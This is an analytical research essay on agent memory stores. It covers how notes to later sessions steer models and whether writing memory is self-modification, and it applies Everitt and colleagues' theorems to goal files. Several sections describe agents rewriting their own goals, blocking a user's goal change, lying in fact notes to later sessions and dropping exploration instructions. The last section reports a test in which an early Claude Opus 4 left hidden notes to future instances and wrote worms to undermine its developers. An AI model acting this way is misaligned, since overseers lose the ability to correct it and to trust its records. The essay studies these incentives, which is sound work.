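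*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models under a rule where declining to answer earns a fixed amount, as checking does in the shipping example. One test gave the model the threshold and the probability that its answer was correct. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it), the 12 main models averaged 0.037. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.46 and 0.31.

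The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the threshold it stated. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have raised it. These results do not cover frontier models. Moon reports that four frontier models in earlier work by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but all four scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had always abstained.

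Larger models can also be sensitive to wording when they read a memory store. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, gave models six short memories and let them check the source of one. A field in the store indicated which memory to check, either by its identifier or by a description of why it mattered. Claude Opus 5 checked the intended memory in 0 of 40 runs with the identifier and in all 40 with the description. Adding the identifier in brackets after the description reduced the count to 0. In 72 other scenarios, written by a model, the same addition lowered the rate at which Opus 5 checked the intended memory by 41 percentage points.

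GPT-5.6 models followed both forms, so the wording that works best for one model may be unnecessary or counterproductive for another. An instruction's position also matters, and Nakayashiki cites earlier evidence that the effect of position varies between models. *Decision Context* reports that agents follow memories written as directives more consistently than memories that describe a past correction, so a writer can change what a reader does without giving it any new facts.

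Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this by giving the reader every fact the writer had. A task had two tools, and a log of at least 180 runs of each showed that one was clearly more reliable. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson about the failure. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, readers chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note.

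Another condition replaced the lesson with a bare instruction to use the worse tool. The table shows the results for nine of the models.

| Model | Chose the worse tool after reading its own lesson | Increase caused by the bare instruction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 21 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 55 |
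| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0.1 or less |

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed the bare instruction but sometimes followed a lesson they had written themselves. The assumption that agents respond optimally held in this test for the three models in the last row, though the choice was easy and the record was clear. Some of the other models' switches were not clearly mistakes, because if failures might be related, a recent one could indicate a continuing fault. The effect was 18 percentage points when the log was unclear about whether failures were independent, and 4 when it included a statement that they were.

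These differences mean that a modeller has to measure the particular reader. One way is to run session 2 on contexts that are identical except for the note, and record how often it checks. If it checks with probability $c$ after a given note, the expected payoff at a true risk of 0.3 is

$$0.8\,c - 0.5\,(1 - c) = -0.5 + 1.3\,c.$$

Session 1 gains 0.13 for every 10 percentage points that new wording adds to the checking rate, whether or not that wording is accurate.

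## Whether writing to memory or a prompt is self-modification

A note to the next session can record a fact, such as a risk of 0.3, or an instruction, such as "check before shipping", which affects what that session does with the facts it has. The instruction looks more like a change to the agent itself, and researchers differ on whether to call it one. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through the files that coding agents reread in each session, calls this form of persistence a "self-modification loop". *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly lists the system prompt, the memory store and the user profile as parts of an agent that evolve while its weights stay the same. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) instead writes a later response as $y = G(U', R(U', M'))$, where $U'$ is the new input, $R$ the retrieval rule and $M'$ the updated store. The function $G$ is the language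 model, which stays the same in every session.

### One function throughout

Writing a note to memory or a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any given context would produce the same output probabilities before and after. On this view, the note is part of the world, like the code the agent edits, and reading it is an ordinary observation.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, offer some support for this view. They define a policy as a map from the agent's full history of actions and observations to its next action. After every reward, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, revises its estimate of how good each action is. Its preferred action changes as it learns, but they don't count this as policy modification, because a single map from histories to actions covers everything the agent does.

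Suppose a Q-learning agent chooses between the north and south servers, starting with an estimate of 0.5 for each. It tries north, gets a reward of 0 and moves its estimate for north halfway towards that reward, to 0.25. It now prefers south. Anyone who knows the update rule can work out both preferences from the history, so the agent has followed one policy all along. The same applies to an agent with a notes file. If the history includes everything that anyone has written to the file, it determines the file's contents, and one policy, mapping histories to probabilities of actions, covers the choices in session 2.

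The same reasoning applies to a neural network that updates its weights after every reward by a fixed training rule, since those weights also follow from the history. If the Q-learning remark shows that writing notes is not self-modification, it shows the same for these weight updates. The remark therefore gives no reason to decide whether an agent modifies itself by whether its weights are frozen.

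### A new policy for every store

Let $F(a \mid m, o)$ be the probability that a session takes action $a$ when the store holds $m$ and the session observes $o$. $F$ includes the frozen weights and the scaffold's retrieval rule. If we hold $m$ fixed, what remains is a policy over observations alone:

$$\pi_m(a \mid o) = F(a \mid m, o).$$

In the server example, with a note that always reaches session 2, three possible stores give three policies.

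| What the store holds | Chance that session 2 picks north |
|---|---|
| "The north server works" | 1 |
| "The south server works" | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 |

When session 1 writes the note, it selects which of these policies runs next. This matches Everitt and colleagues' 2016 formal definition of policy modification. In their model, each action has two parts, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, p_{t+1})$. The first part acts on the world, and the second names a policy. An interpreter $\iota$ turns the name into the policy $\pi_{t+1} = \iota(p_{t+1})$, which chooses the next action. An agent that always selects its current policy again is non-modifying.

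They suggest computer programs as the names and a program interpreter as $\iota$. For a language-model agent, the stored text can be the name, and the frozen model with its scaffold can be the interpreter. The pair $(A_1, W_1)$ in the two-session diagram then corresponds to $(\check{a}_t, p_{t+1})$.

The model needs names because a policy's output includes the choice of the next policy, and there are always more functions that output policies than there are policies, so some policies have no name. Stored text can probably name far fewer policies than a program can, since a frozen model may have many behaviours that no text would elicit. Different texts can also select nearly the same policy, as when Moon's small models barely responded to the threshold in their prompts. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model overestimates an agent's ability to modify itself, since it lets the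 agent make any modification at any time.

Writing notes is also an imperfect fit for self-modification when other people read them. The 2016 theorems about what self-modifying agents choose assume that an agent's modifications don't affect what it observes of the world. That assumption fails if a manager reads the notes file and assigns an extra engineer, so the theorems may not carry over to such cases.

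### The same probabilities either way

We can turn either description into the other. Given a fixed function $F$, we treat each possible store as a name and set $\iota(m) = \pi_m$. Given a set of names and an interpreter, we define a fixed function that reads the name as an input:

$$F(a \mid p, o) = \iota(p)(a \mid o).$$

Both descriptions have the same factor for session 2 in the joint distribution, so they give the same probability for every outcome, the same expected utility for every write and the same result for every experiment. Both include the path from $W_1$ through the store to utility, and so any incentive that depends on it. No observation of the agent's behaviour could show that one description is right and the other wrong.

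The conversion also works for much more drastic changes. The 2016 paper's example of policy modification is the Gödel machine, a hypothetical agent that can rewrite any part of its own source code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. But we could equally say that the hardware follows one fixed rule, which is to run whatever code is in memory.

The disagreement is about what to include in the agent.

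| What counts as the agent | What a write does | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and scaffold | Changes something the agent will observe | No |
| Weights, scaffold and the store's current contents | Selects the agent's next policy | Yes |
| The whole system across all its sessions | Adds to the history that one policy responds to | No |

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose treating a group of agents as a single agent if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Their example is a learning system in which an actor picks whatever action a critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward. Neither part maximises the reward, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does. A modeller could apply the same test to a series of sessions joined by a store.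 If one goal predicts what the sessions do together, it is reasonable to include the store in the agent. If a store serves several users with conflicting aims, a single goal may predict very little.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated a similar boundary for people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in New York and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

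"The Extended Mind" applies its argument only to notebooks like Otto's, which he always has with him, can consult easily and trusts. It more tentatively adds a fourth condition, that he endorsed each entry in the past. Claude Code's index file meets the first two conditions because the scaffold loads it into every session. GitHub's Copilot is prompted to check each memory against the code, so its memories fail the third condition if it follows that prompt. Entries written by another user's session may fail the fourth.

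The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing does not become part of a mind just because the mind depends on it. This objection has some force for software agents, because a coding agent depends on the code repository at least as heavily as on its notes. If dependence were enough, the repository would be part of the agent too. The conditions about access and trust rule out some of these cases, but a configuration file that an agent opens in every session and trusts completely could still meet them.

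Even if we accept the notebook argument and include the store in the agent, it doesn't follow that every write to the store is self-modification. When Otto writes a new address in his notebook, he learns something, but nobody would normally say that he has modified himself. To tell which writes are self-modification, we need some way to distinguish a new belief from a new way of choosing.

### Values and the rules behind them

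Causal models have a notation for this distinction. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give every variable in a diagram a partner, its mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its direct causes. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the decision rule. The resulting mechanised graph has three types of arrow:

- arrows between ordinary variables, which cannot form a cycle
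- an arrow from each mechanism variable to the variable it governs
- arrows between mechanism variables, which may form cycles

They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse had the chance to learn this, it would choose left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese's position to the mouse's decision rule. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has learned, changes the value of the position variable but not the decision rule.

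Kenton and colleagues use such responses to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a reinforcement-learning policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. A frozen language model with a store is a less clear case. If someone swaps the two servers and the model records the swap in session 1, it chooses differently in session 2 without retraining. The weights and store together have adapted, even though the function $F$ is unchanged.

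The labels in these graphs also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or incorrect. The blueprint is a decision when the graph includes all three variables, but if the modeller leaves it out, the thermometer becomes a decision, because its design would have been different if people measured temperature on another scale. Similarly, a modeller who leaves out $W_1$ may find that the contents of the notes file adapt to how session 2 reads them, and label the file as the decision.

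### An arrow from a note to a rule

To represent a write as policy modification, we would need an arrow from $W_1$, an ordinary variable, to $\Pi_{A_2}$, the rule for session 2's action. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for constructing a mechanised graph from experiments returns an error if it finds such an arrow, because it permits only three other types. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition is stricter still, because a separate model containing only mechanism variables determines all the rules.

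*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) developed the multi-agent version of these graphs. According to the summary in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024), the arrows that the 2023 paper adds into decision rules come only from other mechanisms. The 2024 paper does allow an intervention to replace a decision rule or change what the rule depends on, which can represent a developer editing the agent's prompt. But an intervention has no cause within the graph, so it cannot show what session 1 would gain by making the same edit.

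Kenton and colleagues draw arrows from values to a later rule once, in an appendix. In their example, an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule in round 2 depends on its choice and reward in round 1, so the graph has arrows from both values to that rule. They then remove the round 1 values by averaging over them, and merge the two rounds. The final graph has an arrow from the mechanism for the reward to the algorithm's rule. It still shows that the rule adapts to the rewards, but no longer shows that the first choice affected the later rule. Doing the same for a notes file would remove the write whose incentive we want to study.

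If we keep the arrow instead, we lose other things. In a mechanised graph, the rules are settled before any ordinary variable takes its value, which makes it clear whether an experiment changes one event or the rule behind many. With an arrow from $W_1$ to $\Pi_{A_2}$, changing a single note does both. The graph also acquires a new kind of loop. What session 1 should write depends on how session 2 reads notes, so an arrow already runs from $\Pi_{A_2}$ to $\Pi_{W_1}$. Adding the new arrow gives

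$$\Pi_{A_2} \rightarrow \Pi_{W_1} \rightarrow W_1 \rightarrow \Pi_{A_2}.$$

Kenton and colleagues allow loops among rules, where a loop represents players responding to one another. Their proofs do not cover this loop because it passes through an ordinary variable.

The path test for incentives becomes unreliable too. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. If we draw session 2 as a chance node with an assumed policy, an arrow from $W_1$ into that policy breaks this condition. Their example is a recommender whose click predictor learns from users whom earlier posts had influenced. The ordinary diagram does not show this system's incentive to shape opinions.

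The simplest solution is to treat the stored text as a value and $F$ as the rule, as in the two-session diagram. The write then changes $M_2$, session 2 reads it, and $F$ stays fixed, so the graph needs no new type of arrow. The drawback is that a phone number and "never ask for confirmation" are both possible values of $M_2$. To treat them differently, we need criteria from outside the graph.

### Facts, rules and code

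One criterion is how far a write changes the agent's responses to other inputs. We can measure this as the average difference between the policies before and after the write:

$$\Delta(m, m') = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\pi_{m'}(a \mid o) - \pi_m(a \mid o)\big|\Big].$$

$\Delta$ is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the agent never again responds as it would have without the change. Its value depends on which requests the agent receives. In an invented example, 1% of requests need a certain phone number, 30% involve a test server, and 20% involve a risky step. Each stored fact completely changes the response to the requests it concerns. The agent asks for confirmation before risky steps 90% of the time without the instruction "never ask for confirmation" and 10% of the time with it.

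| Stored text | Change in responses, $\Delta$ | Change if every request already includes the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number | 0.01 | 0 |
| "The test server is down" | 0.30 | 0 |
| "Never ask for confirmation" | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The server's status ranks above the instruction in the middle column, so breadth alone doesn't separate facts from rules. The last column does separate them, because the stored phone number makes no difference if the user supplies it in the request, whereas the instruction still changes what the agent does.

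Reading the text to see whether it states a goal or a rule works less well than measuring its effect. The lessons in Nakayashiki's tool-choice test described an unlucky failure, but they swayed some models that already had the full record, so they worked partly as rules. An instruction can also have no effect because the agent already behaves as instructed.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives a harder case. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might store the belief that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. It would then apply its values very differently, although the stored sentence mentions no goal. The test in the last column does not settle this case, because the result depends on whether we count the sentence as a fact. If we do, and include it in every request, the stored copy makes no difference. If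 we count it as part of the agent's goal and leave it out, the difference may be large. Herd contrasts this belief with the harmless one that certain reports belong in a certain folder, and thinks it would be difficult to block one sort of learning without losing the other.

It is easier to check whether a computer executes the written content as code. A new tool doesn't change how the model responds to a given text, but it can change what that response does. If the agent rewrites a release script, the command "run the release script" has a different effect in the next session. The computer also executes code exactly, unlike a model, which follows an instruction only with some probability.

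"A change to executed code" is a poor definition of self-modification. Rewriting a system prompt changes only text but can affect every response, while adding a script that formats dates may affect almost nothing.

### Undoing a write

If the weights are frozen, restoring the complete store and scaffold restores the original policy exactly, because every later session then starts from the same input as before. Restoring part of the store may not be enough. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description in its prompt called for careful answers, and an edited version called for brief, decisive ones. The edited agent built up memory during interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

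A second model scored how decisive the answers were on five ambiguous tasks. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 for the edited agent with memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. By this measure,

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

of the change remained. The result shows that deleting an instruction does not necessarily undo its effects, but it doesn't show that the edited description caused what remained. The memory also recorded that users preferred quick answers, which might have had the same effect on an agent that nobody had edited. The experiment had no condition with the original description throughout and a memory of the same interactions.

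Tallam's follow-up used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the original agent's answer to the same task.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description with memory | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The large apparent leftover effect in the last row mainly shows that adding unrelated text to the context changes the answers. The memory in that row was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers that no tested model had written, so nothing in that prompt came from the edit. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up does not establish leftover memory as the mechanism.

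Reversibility is useful for judging the risk of a write, but it is a poor test of whether the write is self-modification, because it depends at least as much on record-keeping as on what the agent changed. A weight update is as easy to undo as a prompt edit if someone has kept a copy of the old weights, and an overwritten prompt may be lost for good if no one kept a copy. Restoring the old weights or prompt also doesn't undo what the agent did to the outside world in the meantime.

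Applied to five kinds of write, the criteria often disagree.

| Write | Changes responses when the facts are supplied | States a goal or rule | Executed as code | What undoing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number | No | No | No | Deleting the entry |
| "Never ask for confirmation" | Yes, before risky steps | Yes | No | Deleting it and any later notes it influenced |
| A rewritten system prompt | Yes, possibly everywhere | Usually | No | Restoring the old text and checking later notes |
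| A new tool | Only where the agent would use it | Not usually | Yes | Removing it and repairing code that relies on it |
| A weight update | Yes, possibly everywhere | Not in readable form | No, but it changes the model that interprets the text | Restoring saved weights |

Self-modification can't require a readable rule or a new program, because a weight update contains neither and is the clearest case of self-modification in ordinary speech. The first criterion is closest to the ordinary meaning, and it is a matter of degree. The phone number is at one end, and a broad prompt rewrite or weight update is at the other. "Never ask for confirmation" falls in between, and where depends on how often the agent takes risky steps and how reliably the model follows the instruction.

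### Five layers

Tallam sorts changes by where they happen. The five layers are pretraining, the later training that shapes the model's conduct, the self-description in the prompt, memory, and any weight changes during use. In Tallam's words, editing the self-description "alters the instruction", whereas changing the weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction". Each layer $\ell$ gets a score for how hard it is to govern,

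$$g_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell\, c_\ell\, (1 - r_\ell)}{o_\ell + 0.05},$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is how often the layer changes, $c_\ell$ how strongly it affects behaviour, $r_\ell$ how reversible it is and $o_\ell$ how easily people can observe it. Tallam chose the values for illustration and did not measure them.

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
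| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes during use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The ranking is very sensitive to reversibility. If the operator saves the weights before each update, their reversibility becomes 0.95 and their score falls from 0.90 to 0.05. The self-description has a reversibility of 0.95 in the table, but in Tallam's first experiment 68% of the change remained after the restoration. Using the share that was reversed, 0.32, would raise the self-description's score from 0.02 to 0.32.

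The scheme is useful for deciding what to review. A person can compare two versions of a prompt line by line, but it is much harder to predict the effect of 500 stored memories by reading them. Tallam also sensibly argues that people should review an agent at the pace of its deepest changing layer, because a late correction may leave behind notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions under the old instructions.

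The layers are less helpful for deciding whether a write is self-modification. A phone number and the instruction "never ask for confirmation" belong to the same layer if both are in the memory file. The instruction changes layer if the agent moves it to the self-description, even when the scaffold loads both files in full and the model follows it equally well in either place. Tools and control code have no layer of their own, although an agent that rewrites its control loop can change what every later session reads.

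## Incentives to change or protect the goals a later session will read

If the store holds the agent's goal, session 1 can edit that goal and so change what session 2 will try to achieve. Whether session 1 gains from an edit depends on which goal it uses to judge the results, and on whether it takes the edit's effect on session 2 into account when planning.

### Three ways to value an edit

Suppose ten tests are failing, and a goal file contains the line "repair the tests". Session 1 can edit the file, and session 2 then reads it and does the work. Under the present goal, session 2 scores one point for each test it repairs, and it would repair six by working honestly. Session 1 could replace that line with "always score ten", a goal that awards ten points whatever happens. A session with that goal has no reason to repair anything, so we assume it repairs nothing.

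In 2016, Everitt and colleagues defined three ways in which an agent that can change its own goal might value the future. Let $x_k$ be everything the agent has done and observed in the world up to step $k$, leaving out its edits. Let $u_k$ be the goal in force at step $k$, which scores each step between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma < 1$ be the discount on later steps. At step $t$, the three values are

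$$
\begin{aligned}
V^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(x_k)\Big], \\
V^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(x_k)\Big], \\
V^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(x_k)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

Under $\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$, the present policy chooses every later action, whatever edits the agent makes, while under $\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}$, each later action comes from the policy that the edits have put in place by then. A hedonistic agent scores each step by the goal it will have after that step's edit. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present goal and assumes that edits won't change its later actions. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but accounts for how edits will change its later actions.

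In the goal-file example, only session 2 scores points, so each sum reduces to a single number.

| What session 1 does | Tests repaired | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves "repair the tests" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Writes "always score ten" | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites the file, and the realistic agent leaves it alone. The ignorant agent expects six repaired tests whether or not it rewrites the file, so it may do either. If it does rewrite the file, nobody repairs the tests.

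In a similar example from the 2016 paper, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its goal with "return 1". A hedonistic agent types the command and then only needs to stop anyone from changing the goal back. A realistic agent doesn't type it, because an agent that scores 1 for any move would win fewer games.

### What the theorems establish

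Theorem 14 in the 2016 paper generalises the hedonistic column. Each step scores at most 1, so no policy can have a value above $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that always selects the goal "score 1 whatever happens" has exactly this value, regardless of what it does in the world, so it is optimal. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the new goal will change its behaviour, because a hedonistic agent judges the changed behaviour by the new goal.

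Theorem 15 states that two policies have equal ignorant values if they take the same action in the world and differ only in one edit. This is because the edit does not affect the present goal or, by assumption, the agent's beliefs about the world, and the ignorant agent predicts its later actions from its present policy. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore make a ruinous edit or none at all.

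In practice, an edit often has some small benefit that breaks the tie. Suppose deleting the goal file frees enough disk space to make the test runs slightly faster, which the agent values at 0.1 of a test. The ignorant value of deleting the file is then 6.1, compared with 6 for keeping it, so the agent deletes it and session 2 starts without a goal.

Theorem 16 covers realistic agents. Let $Q_1(h, a)$ be the realistic value, by the original goal, of taking action $a$ after history $h$. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then every policy $\pi_t$ that the agent later adopts satisfies

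$$Q_1\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

for each history $h$ that the agent's own actions can lead to. Its later selves act as well, by the original goal, as the original policy would have.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the action at step $t$, which includes the choice of the next policy, is optimal by the original goal. If the next policy would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation, the agent could have kept $\pi_1$, which would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. Because the agent assigns every observation a positive probability, keeping $\pi_1$ would have had a higher expected value, which contradicts the supposition that the action was optimal.

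The theorem allows edits that are no worse by the original goal, such as rewording "repair the tests" as "fix the failing tests" or replacing code with a faster equivalent. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy makes no edits, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids edits that are worse by the original goal, however it breaks ties.

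They also assume that the agent knows what each edit will do. That is a strong assumption for a language-model agent, because session 1 can only predict how the model will interpret the text in session 2. A realistic agent could shorten the goal file because it wrongly believes that nothing important will be lost. The theorem also doesn't cover the tests, and an agent that keeps its goal may still gain by changing what it will observe.

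### When a user wants to change the goal

Suppose a user plans to replace "repair the tests" with "update the documentation" before session 2 starts. Session 2 would then score eight out of ten on the new task and repair no tests. Session 1 can prevent the change, for instance by making the file read-only or leaving a copy of the old goal where session 2 will find it. The 2016 model leaves out changes that other people make, but the three definitions extend to them easily.

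| What happens | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user replaces the goal | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Session 1 prevents the change | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The realistic agent gains six points by preventing the change, although it is the only one of the three agents that reliably leaves its own goal unchanged. Both results follow because a session with a different goal repairs no tests, whoever wrote that goal. If the user will make the change with probability $p$, and preventing it takes time that would have repaired one test, the agent should prevent it when $5 > 6(1-p)$, that is, when $p > 1/6$.

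The hedonistic agent welcomes this user's edit because documentation is the easier task. It would resist a change to a harder task or any attempt to undo "always score ten".

Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction as a defect of realistic agents and mention two related defects. First, if the agent's goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent has a reason to make itself stop learning. Second, it may remove instructions to explore. Suppose the goal file tells each session to try an untested method one time in ten, and untested methods repair four tests on average while tested ones repair six. The instruction lowers the expected score from 6 to 5.8, so a realistic agent would delete it if no later sessions could benefit from the discoveries.

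In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues redrew the problem as an influence diagram. An agent is time-inconsistent if its preferred plan changes as its goal changes. For example, it might spend the morning moving rocks into an area and the afternoon clearing them out to make room for diamonds. A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent plans for the fact that its later decisions may serve a changed goal, whereas a TI-ignoring agent plans as if those decisions would serve its present goal. The paper identifies TI-considering agents with the realistic agents described earlier. TI-ignoring agents value edits as ignorant agents do, but a designer may choose this deliberately, and the agent may have an accurate model of what edits do.

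For a TI-considering agent, session 2 is a separate player whose utility depends on the goal file. The diagram contains the path

$$W_1 \rightarrow M_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow U^{(1)},$$

where $U^{(1)}$ is the utility that session 1 assigns by its present goal. The path admits an instrumental control incentive on the goal file. In the diagram that a TI-ignoring agent optimises, session 2 serves session 1's goal and does not read a new one, so there is no arrow $M_2 \rightarrow A_2$ and the path disappears. Session 2 does in fact read the file and follow it. The missing arrow describes session 1's objective and not the world.

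Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
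|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and both switches | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |

The standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive at the time, so it behaves like the hedonistic agent. The choice between the other two depends on whether protecting the goal from accidents matters more than letting users change it. A TI-ignoring agent lets the user edit the file, but has no reason to restore it if a faulty script overwrites it.

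Training may favour one type without anyone intending it. The 2021 paper cites analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a learning algorithm that evaluates an action by what the agent actually does next, are naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action next, may be naturally TI-ignoring. Developers train language models by other methods, so we can't infer from these results which type a coding agent resembles.

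### Goal files that also contain facts

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's beliefs and goals do not depend on its edits. The 2016 model also gives every later policy the full history, whereas session 2 has only the store's record of it. If the goal file also records which server works, an edit changes both session 2's goal and its observations, so the assumption fails.

A size limit on the file is enough to cause a harmful change to the goal. Suppose one entry has room for the full goal, "repair the tests without deleting any", but a note about the working server fits only if the goal is shortened to "make the tests pass". With the shorter goal, session 2 deletes some of the tests instead of repairing them.

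| What session 2 can read | Tests repaired |
|---|---|
| The full goal only | 4 |
| The shorter goal and the note | 5 |
| The full goal, and the note in a separate entry | 6 |

If the goal and the note share one entry, a realistic agent shortens the goal, because five repaired tests are better than four. Session 2 then acts worse by the original goal than it could have with the same facts, which Theorem 16 would otherwise rule out. If the note has a separate entry, the agent keeps the full goal.

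The 2021 paper divides the assumption into three parts, and each can fail for a goal file:

- The goal must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's own decisions. This fails if a second agent reads the file and cooperates only with agents whose stated goal is to share resources.
- The goal must be uninformative about how the world works. This fails if a user changes "repair the tests" to "repair the tests on the north server" because the south server is down.
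- Each goal must score states of the world, and not the text of later goals. This fails for a goal such as "keep this file unchanged".

When all three conditions hold, a TI-considering agent's only reason to influence the file is to preserve its goal, meaning that session 2 will still choose actions that are optimal by session 1's goal. If the file is informative, the agent may also want to provoke the user into editing it, since the edit could reveal something useful. If the other two conditions hold, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the goal even when the file is informative, because it plans as if later sessions would not see the new text.

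We can recover much of this by splitting $M_2$ into a goal part $G_2$ and a fact part $F_2$, which are written separately. If $G_2$ meets the three conditions, the results for both types of agent apply to it, but not to $F_2$. Suppose the user has changed the goal to "update the documentation" and session 1 cannot change it back. A TI-considering session 1 could write in the fact part that the documentation is already finished. If session 2 believes this and turns to the failing tests, session 1 gains six points. A TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by this lie, because it plans as if session 2 were going to repair the tests anyway. Its notes may still be of little use to session 2, since it wrote them for a session that would repair the tests.

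Separating the goal part from the fact part also requires deciding which sentences are goals. An entry in the fact part can change what the goal means without changing its wording, as in Herd's example of an agent that revises its belief about who counts as "people".

### Notes to future instances

These results concern agents that optimise exactly, so we need experiments to find out whether a language model tries to pass on its goals. Some evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on the testing of new models. The safety lab Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic's 2025 system card on the model. A passage quoted in *notes on claude 4 system card* describes the model writing self-propagating worms, fabricating legal documents and "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself", all to undermine its developers' intentions.

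We would expect a TI-considering agent to leave a hidden note of this kind, because it has a reason to influence later instances that might otherwise serve a different goal. But the test used system prompts that encouraged such reasoning, and the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. In its own tests, which Gruber (2025) quotes, Anthropic found no significant signs of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals in any version. Both findings can be true, since a model can pursue a goal suggested in a prompt without having a stable hidden goal of its own.

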